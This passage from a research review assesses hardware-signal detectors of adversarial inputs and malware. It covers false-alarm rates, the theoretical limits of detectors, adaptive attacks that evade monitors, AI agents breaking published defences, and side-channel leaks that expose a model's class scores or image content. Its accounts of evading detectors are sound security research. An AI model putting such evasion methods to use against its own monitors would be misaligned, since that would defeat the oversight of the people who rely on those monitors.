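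Other programs also cause errors, because a counter records everything that happens on its processor core. Monitoring software therefore has to save the count whenever the operating system switches to another program and restore it when the monitored program resumes. Many published detectors did not do this. The operating system switched away from one malware sample 11,735 times in a minute, and Das and colleagues estimate that this would have contaminated or cut short about 15% of its data.

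To measure the effect on detection, they rebuilt a published malware detector with and without this correction. The correction raised its average score for telling malware from benign programs only from 87% to 89%. It helped more when a decision tree had to tell 14 malware families and Internet Explorer apart. The tree's average F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.82, and its score for one family rose from 0.62 to 0.94. Even with the correction, the detector confused Internet Explorer with malware too often for practical use.

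Reading a counter can also change the count. Das and colleagues tested a detector for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's own code. Each fragment ends in a return instruction that the processor usually mispredicts, so the detector looks for six mispredicted returns within a small number of instructions. It caught 19% of detection opportunities when it read the counters after every six mispredictions, 12% when it read them after every three, and none when it read them after every one. Each reading interrupts the program, which adds to the instruction count, and the interruption often comes slightly late.

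Das and colleagues warn that variations of 1 to 5% can make a security detector perform poorly. Derasari and colleagues found inconsistent differences of about 1% between legitimate and adversarial inputs.

### How rare must false alarms be?

In another test of the same method, the detector raised 79 correct alarms and 2,019 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms were correct. Yet with a slightly stricter threshold, its false positive rate was only about 0.01%. A low rate can still produce many false alarms because a detector checks so much ordinary activity.

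The same arithmetic applies to adversarial inputs. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. These rates are close to those of EMShepherd. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, T the share of these that the detector catches, and F the false positive rate. With p at 0.01% and T at 90%, the results are:

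| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Catching more attacks hardly helps, because a detector with a 10% false positive rate would raise 99,990 false alarms even if it caught all 100 attacks.

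To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, researchers would also need to test it on about 30,000 independent legitimate inputs without a single false alarm. AdvScan's test was probably too small to rule out rates up to 0.047%. At that rate, about 18% of its alarms would be correct even if it caught every attack.

A less accurate detector can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a second check. In the example with a false positive rate of 10%, a slower and better second detector would have to examine about 100,000 inputs instead of a million, though the first detector would miss ten attacks. The first detector would not work if each alarm stopped a car or called an engineer.

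### Detecting cache attacks

Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?*, reviewed detectors for spy programs that learn secrets by observing the processor's cache. They found that in many proposals, researchers had not properly considered what the detector's accuracy would mean in practice and had left out some of the computing time it used. Many of the detectors were also slow, or their speed was not reported. Most proposals assumed an attacker who does not try to hide.

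The vast majority of the proposals had no code or data available, so Kosasih and colleagues built a similar detector themselves. It matched the published results on standard attacks. They then hid an attack inside a benign program, and the counters showed no statistically significant change. The published results therefore seem to have been real but limited to attacks that were easy to detect. Kosasih and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not ready for real-world use.

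### Faults in the detector

A detector can also break. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in 140 designs for malware detectors built into hardware. A fault could be a flipped bit in a stored number or a comparison stuck on one answer, and it could come from ageing, a manufacturing defect or deliberate tampering.

In a decision tree that used four counters, the worst single fault reduced the share of malware detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. In this tree, 3.9% of the possible faults lowered detection by five percentage points or more, compared with 22.6% in a small neural network. The neural network result is relevant to BARE-AI, whose circuit design includes a tiny neural network as its detector.

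The owner of a device might not notice the damage, because measuring how many attacks a detector misses requires labelled examples, which a device in use does not have. A drop in alarms could also look like a drop in attacks. Replaying recordings of known attacks from time to time would reveal a large drop in the detection rate.

Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues propose protecting the most critical parts of the tree. They calculate that protecting 16 of its 115 parts would limit the worst loss to 3.3 percentage points, assuming the protection always works. Another option is to let ten detectors vote, which takes about ten times the circuitry. When the votes counted equally, no single fault they tested in a four-counter design lowered detection by as much as five percentage points. They have not yet tested any of this on a physical chip.

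### How defenders responded

Some of these problems have technical solutions. Das and colleagues recommend saving and restoring the counters at every program switch and checking results on several kinds of processor. They also cite earlier research in which corrections reduced the variation in instruction counts from about 1% to less than 0.002%. In *A Cautionary Tale* (2021), Zhou and colleagues write that many researchers had avoided the shortcomings Zhou's team described in 2018.

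*PerSpectron* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues, 2020) proposed building a detector for cache and related attacks into the processor. Software can read only about four programmable counters at once on recent Intel processors, but a built-in detector can use many more signals. Its method selected 106 of the 1,159 events available in a processor simulator. Malicious software could not switch the detector off, even if it controlled the operating system. As with SAMURAI, though, only a chip maker could add the detector.

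*Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022) is the most direct reply to the critics. It is a summary by KAUST, a Saudi university, of work co-written by Maniatakos, one of AdvHunter's developers. It describes how counters were used in a US defence research programme to protect power grids, and in an Intel technology that Microsoft's security software uses.

Microsoft announced in 2021 that it would use the Intel technology to detect cryptojacking, in which malware secretly uses a computer to mine cryptocurrency. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system looks for repeated mathematical operations and is on by default. Mining is unusually easy to detect with counters because it has to repeat the same calculations for a long time to make money. An adversarial picture does not require any particular calculation and may pass through the network only once.

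### What applies to neural networks

Monitoring neural-network inference avoids some of the difficulties of malware detection. A malware detector must classify programs it has never seen, while a monitor for one network measures the same code running the same operations each time. The operator can reserve a processor core for the network, allocate memory in advance to prevent most page faults, and choose the best events for that network and chip. The shortage of counters also matters less, because the operator can rerun the network on the same picture to count more events.

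Interference could still be a problem on a busy computer. The operating system switched away from the malware sample about once every 5 milliseconds. At that rate, it would interrupt a 20-millisecond inference about four times. Reserving a core would prevent most of these interruptions, but programs on other cores could still disturb a shared cache and so affect the cache-miss counts behind AdvHunter's best reported result.

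Overlap between training and test data can also affect neural-network studies, as in Zoppi and Ceccarelli's GPU experiment. But it does not always raise a score much, as Zhou and colleagues' averages show.

The regularity of inference is also a disadvantage for detection, because a network normally runs the same code for an adversarial picture as for its original, whereas malware runs different code from a benign program. The most repeatable counts, such as instructions and branches, should therefore be almost the same for both pictures.

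## Attackers who know of the monitoring or can read its signal

Most attacks in the hardware experiments did nothing to avoid the monitor. A real attacker might know about it and mount an adaptive attack, looking for inputs that fool the network and also appear normal to the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone who proposes a defence must try to break it with an adaptive attack.

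### A trace cannot reveal more than the activations

The input determines the activations, and the activations plus noise determine the trace. Let L record whether an input is adversarial, X be the input, A the activations and T the trace. The chain is then

L → X → A → T

and the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives

I(L; T) ≤ I(L; A) ≤ I(L; X)

Here I(L; T) is the mutual information, the number of bits the trace reveals about whether the input is adversarial. Each step can lose some of this information but cannot add to it.

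The same conclusion follows without information theory. Suppose a trace detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs. Someone with the activations and an accurate simulation of the chip could generate an artificial trace for each input, noise included, and run the same detector on it with the same two rates. The best possible detector that reads activations must therefore be at least as good as the best one that reads traces.

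Suppose adversarial and legitimate inputs differ only in how often they produce one feature of the activations, which occurs in 90% of adversarial inputs and 5% of legitimate ones. A detector that reads the activations can catch 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. A power probe that identifies the feature correctly 80% of the time would flag 74% of adversarial inputs and 23% of legitimate ones. If an attacker finds adversarial inputs in which the feature is as rare as in legitimate ones, the probe flags 23% of both groups, and even a perfect probe could not tell them apart.

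The argument assumes that the activations include every value the chip computes from the input. If values left over from the previous picture affect the trace, the comparison has to include that picture too. The argument also assumes that the noise is unrelated to whether the input is adversarial. This fails if an experiment records all its attacks on a warmer chip, and its trace detector can then seem better than any detector that inspects the pictures could be. It also fails if malware computes perturbations on the same chip, but then the extra load is real evidence of an attack.

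The limit applies to the best possible detectors, with unlimited data and computing time, so a hardware monitor could still beat existing software, as EMShepherd did in its developers' comparison. It might also be cheaper, work without access to the picture or the model, or be harder for an attacker to simulate. But if an attacker can make the activations indistinguishable from those of legitimate inputs in the predicted class, every trace detector fails, even if the attacker knows nothing about the chip's power use.

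### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector that resists all perturbations up to a size ε can be used to build a classifier that resists all perturbations up to ε/2.

If an attacker has changed a legitimate picture by at most ε/2, the original lies within ε/2 of the altered picture. The classifier checks every picture in that range until it finds one that the detector accepts, then returns that picture's label. The search will succeed because the range includes the original. Any picture in the range is at most ε from the original, so a robust detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

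This search is far too slow to run in practice, but it gives a way to check ambitious results. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

The same check can be applied, at least approximately, to hardware detectors, because a trace is a noisy function of the input. AdvScan caught over 99.9% of attacks, including FGSM and PGD perturbations of up to 0.1. If that rate held for every possible perturbation of that size, it would imply that a network small enough for a microcontroller could be used to build a classifier that resists nearly all changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps in 255. More likely, stronger attacks would lower the detection rate.

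### What happened to software detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

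One of the ten detectors read activations from inside the network, as SAMURAI does. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks but also flagged 28% of legitimate pictures. An attacker who knew the detector evaded it completely with perturbations that were about a third larger but still invisible. The attacker did not need the exact detector, because pictures designed to evade one copy also evaded another, trained on different data, 84% of the time. Larger perturbations raised this to 98%.

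Another detector worked on the handwritten digits of MNIST because pixels near the edge of those pictures are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs. This makes it more plausible that plain backgrounds also helped the GPU monitor and SAMURAI on MNIST.

Developers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested this way, and weakened all of them. One was a detector that looked for unusual changes in class scores when noise was added to a picture, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%. An attack that made the scores of adversarial pictures resemble those of legitimate ones reduced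 detection to between 10 and 17%, and a refined version reduced it to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that pictures made with the Carlini-Wagner attack tend to lie abnormally close to the boundary between two classes, while those made with PGD tend to make the network abnormally confident. A detector can learn to recognise either trait, but an adversarial input need not have either. This is a concern for EMShepherd and AdvScan, whose developers relied heavily on these two attacks, as it was for SAMURAI with DeepFool.

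*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack whose pictures match the statistics of legitimate ones in every layer of the network at once. An existing detector that examines sets of pictures had recognised standard attacks perfectly from sets of 30 to 50. Against the new attack, detectors on individual layers flagged at most 3% of sets of 100, and 97% of the pictures still fooled the network. Five published detectors also performed close to chance against it.

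When Kaya and colleagues gave much more weight to avoiding detection, the share of pictures that fooled the network fell to 58%. When they matched only the fifth layer, a detector on the fourteenth still flagged every set. By analogy, EMShepherd, which covers several layers, should be harder to evade than AdvScan, which records only the last one.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later detectors have not solved the problem. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports direct attacks on four common types of detector, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of legitimate pictures. It also tests the paper's own verifier, a second network that checks the first one's answer and was trained on attacks against itself. The table gives the share of successful adversarial pictures that each detector accepted. In every row except the last, no pixel changed by more than 8 steps in 255.

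| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the predicted class | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, a score combining all class scores | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from typical activations | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| New verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| New verifier, Carlini-Wagner-style attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

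The four older detectors had AUCs between 0.01 and 0.37, so they generally rated adversarial pictures as more normal than legitimate ones. The verifier did better because it was trained on adaptive attacks. Without that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. But the training covered only attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, and on two of the three datasets the verifier missed about 95% of attacks that instead limit the overall distance from the original picture.

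The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses activations in a more elaborate way, by looking for inconsistencies between layers. Under a direct adaptive attack, robust accuracy with the detector alone was only 21 to 23% at a false positive rate of 5%.

Detecting AI-generated images is a related task, and those detectors are also fragile. In *RAID* (2025), direct attacks reduced the AUC to 0.00 for five of seven detectors and to 0.05 or less for the other two. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that changes of 3 or 4 brightness steps generally made three other detectors unreliable.

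Some results are more encouraging. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector for adversarial patches that kept a higher detection rate than earlier methods under an adaptive attack designed specifically against it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) examines series of queries instead of single inputs, because attackers without access to a model usually have to query it many times. The paper reports that an adaptive attack succeeded only by adding a substantial amount of noise. This approach would not stop someone who prepared a picture on a copy of the model and submitted it once.

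Adaptive attacks may also become easier to carry out. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested AI agents on published defences, and the agents broke 13 to 21% of them. Newer models would probably break more.

### Are physical signals too complex to attack?

Defenders can reply that hardware signals are different. Ding and colleagues argued that the complexity of the electromagnetic signal would make EMShepherd extremely hard to evade. Most strong attacks use gradients, and there is no simple formula for how changing a pixel would alter the field around a chip. The attacker may also not have the same device, and the measurements are noisy.

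These obstacles are real, but similar ones have not protected software defences. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested was a network with an activation function designed to make gradients useless. They used many slightly different inputs to estimate an average direction in which to change an input, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, or to 0.16% for a version also trained on adversarial pictures.

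The strongest of the ten detectors in the 2017 study relied on randomness. It switched off random neurons and checked whether the network still gave the same answer. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required perturbations about five times larger, but these were still invisible and succeeded 98% of the time. Switching off neurons tests how stable the network's answer is. Noise in a power trace provides no such test, because it only blurs the measurement of a computation that has already happened.

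An attacker who matched the activations would not need to predict the signal, but it is not known whether anyone can match them closely enough. Kaya and colleagues matched statistical summaries of the activations, and a trace might reflect details those summaries left out. Matching is also harder on some networks. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is difficult to make one picture produce another's class scores when the network was trained on adversarial examples.

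An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers who fully know the network and the detector would create adversarial pictures whose activations resemble those of real target-class pictures in every monitored layer. They would run these on the physical device, in random order with legitimate pictures and standard attacks, and report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. A second group of pictures would target a model of the trace learned from the researchers' own copy of the device. The researchers would have to limit the perturbation size, because otherwise an attacker could submit a real picture of the target class.

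If the detector flagged the evasive pictures no more often than legitimate ones, the signal's complexity would have provided no protection. If it caught nearly all the evasive pictures while software detectors missed them, the defenders' reply would have real support. If 1,000 attempts produced no successful evasion, the true evasion rate for that attack would probably be below 0.3%. Neither EMShepherd nor AdvScan reports such a test, and AdvScan's simulated attacker only weakened the perturbation.

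### Spies can read the same signal

A trace that reveals a picture's class to a defender can also reveal it to an attacker. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) recovered all ten class scores of a digit classifier from the electromagnetic field of a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M7 core and no protection against side-channel attacks.

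They targeted the softmax function, which converts the class scores into probabilities. In the software library they used, softmax first searches for the highest score, and loading each score leaves a signal in the field. After training neural networks on 1.9 million traces with known scores, the researchers could recover every score from five traces of the same picture. Simpler statistical methods recovered an average of about 66% of the scores after 11 traces in one case and 80% after 10 in another.

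They then used the scores recovered from the traces to create adversarial pictures that fooled the device directly. Many attacks need these scores, and a device that reveals only its final answer would otherwise block them. By comparison, only 57% of the pictures prepared on an imitation of the network fooled the original. Creating one picture could take up to 50,000 inferences, so a detector that watches for series of similar queries might notice the attack.

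This leakage comes from almost the same part of the computation that AdvScan monitors. It supports AdvScan's premise that the last steps of a network leave a detailed trace, but shows that an attacker could use that trace to create the inputs AdvScan is supposed to catch. It also weakens the argument from complexity, because a neural network with three hidden layers learned how the signal relates to the scores.

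Performance counters can also reveal private information. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) studied vision-language models (models that can answer questions about images) running on a user's own computer. The attacker was an ordinary program that ran on the same machine but could not read the image.

The first signal was processing time. Some of these models cut an image into tiles according to its shape and add a reduced view of the whole, which gives three pieces for a portrait image and five for a square one. On an Intel processor, LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds to process three pieces and about 110 to process five, so any program could tell the image's shape from the time.

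The second signal was cache misses, which differed between square images of the same size. Random noise caused an average of 16.9 billion misses, text documents 17.6 billion and synthetic X-rays 17.9 billion. A small decision tree using both signals was 84% accurate at identifying which of four kinds of image the model was processing. Time alone separated the two shapes perfectly but would have given only 50% accuracy, so the remaining accuracy came from cache misses.

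The cache signal is less certain than the timing signal. The X-rays also took about 3% longer than the noise, which may account for some of their additional misses. Hadad and Guri do not describe the order in which they ran the images, so slow changes in the computer could have contributed to the difference. On an AMD processor with a larger cache, noise and X-rays both caused 4.6 billion misses, so a detector based on cache misses might work on one processor and fail on another.

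*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of such leaks, lists other examples. In one, the attacker infers a network's answer from its running time on hardware that skips multiplications by zero. An adversarial input is most likely to change the load on this kind of hardware.

### Hiding the leak would also blind the detector

The standard response to a side channel is to remove the leak or obscure it. If a device's trace no longer depends on the input at all, then by the data-processing inequality, a detector that relies on the trace can only flag adversarial and legitimate inputs at the same rate.

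The countermeasures differ in how much they weaken a detector. Hadad and Guri suggest making the model do the same amount of work for every image, which would increase the time for a portrait image by about 126%. This would hide an image's shape but would not affect most adversarial detectors, because a perturbation does not change the shape. Masking, a stronger measure from cryptography, splits each value into random parts so that no single part reveals it. If it worked perfectly against a probe, it would remove the differences that EMShepherd and AdvScan rely on.

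Hadad and Guri also suggest running random memory operations during inference to add noise. Suppose adversarial and legitimate traces differ by five standard deviations, and the added noise triples the standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate would fall from over 99% to about 25%. A spy who could submit the same picture nine times and average the traces would cancel out the added noise, provided all the variation was random. The defender could do the same, but would have to run nine inferences per picture. The noise would protect better against a spy who sees only one trace of someone else's private image.

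Restricting access to the signal avoids some of this conflict. An operating system can stop ordinary programs from reading performance counters while still letting a trusted monitor read them, which Hadad and Guri recommend as the most immediate defence against cache leakage. An operating system cannot restrict access to an electromagnetic field, because anyone who can place a probe near the chip can record it. A shielded case with the defender's probe inside would help if attackers could not open it.

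Counters built into an accelerator are the most compatible with hiding the leak, because the chip could mask its external signals and still count zeros internally. But even if the chip output only the detector's verdict, an attacker could use it as feedback, as in the evasion test by Yan and colleagues.
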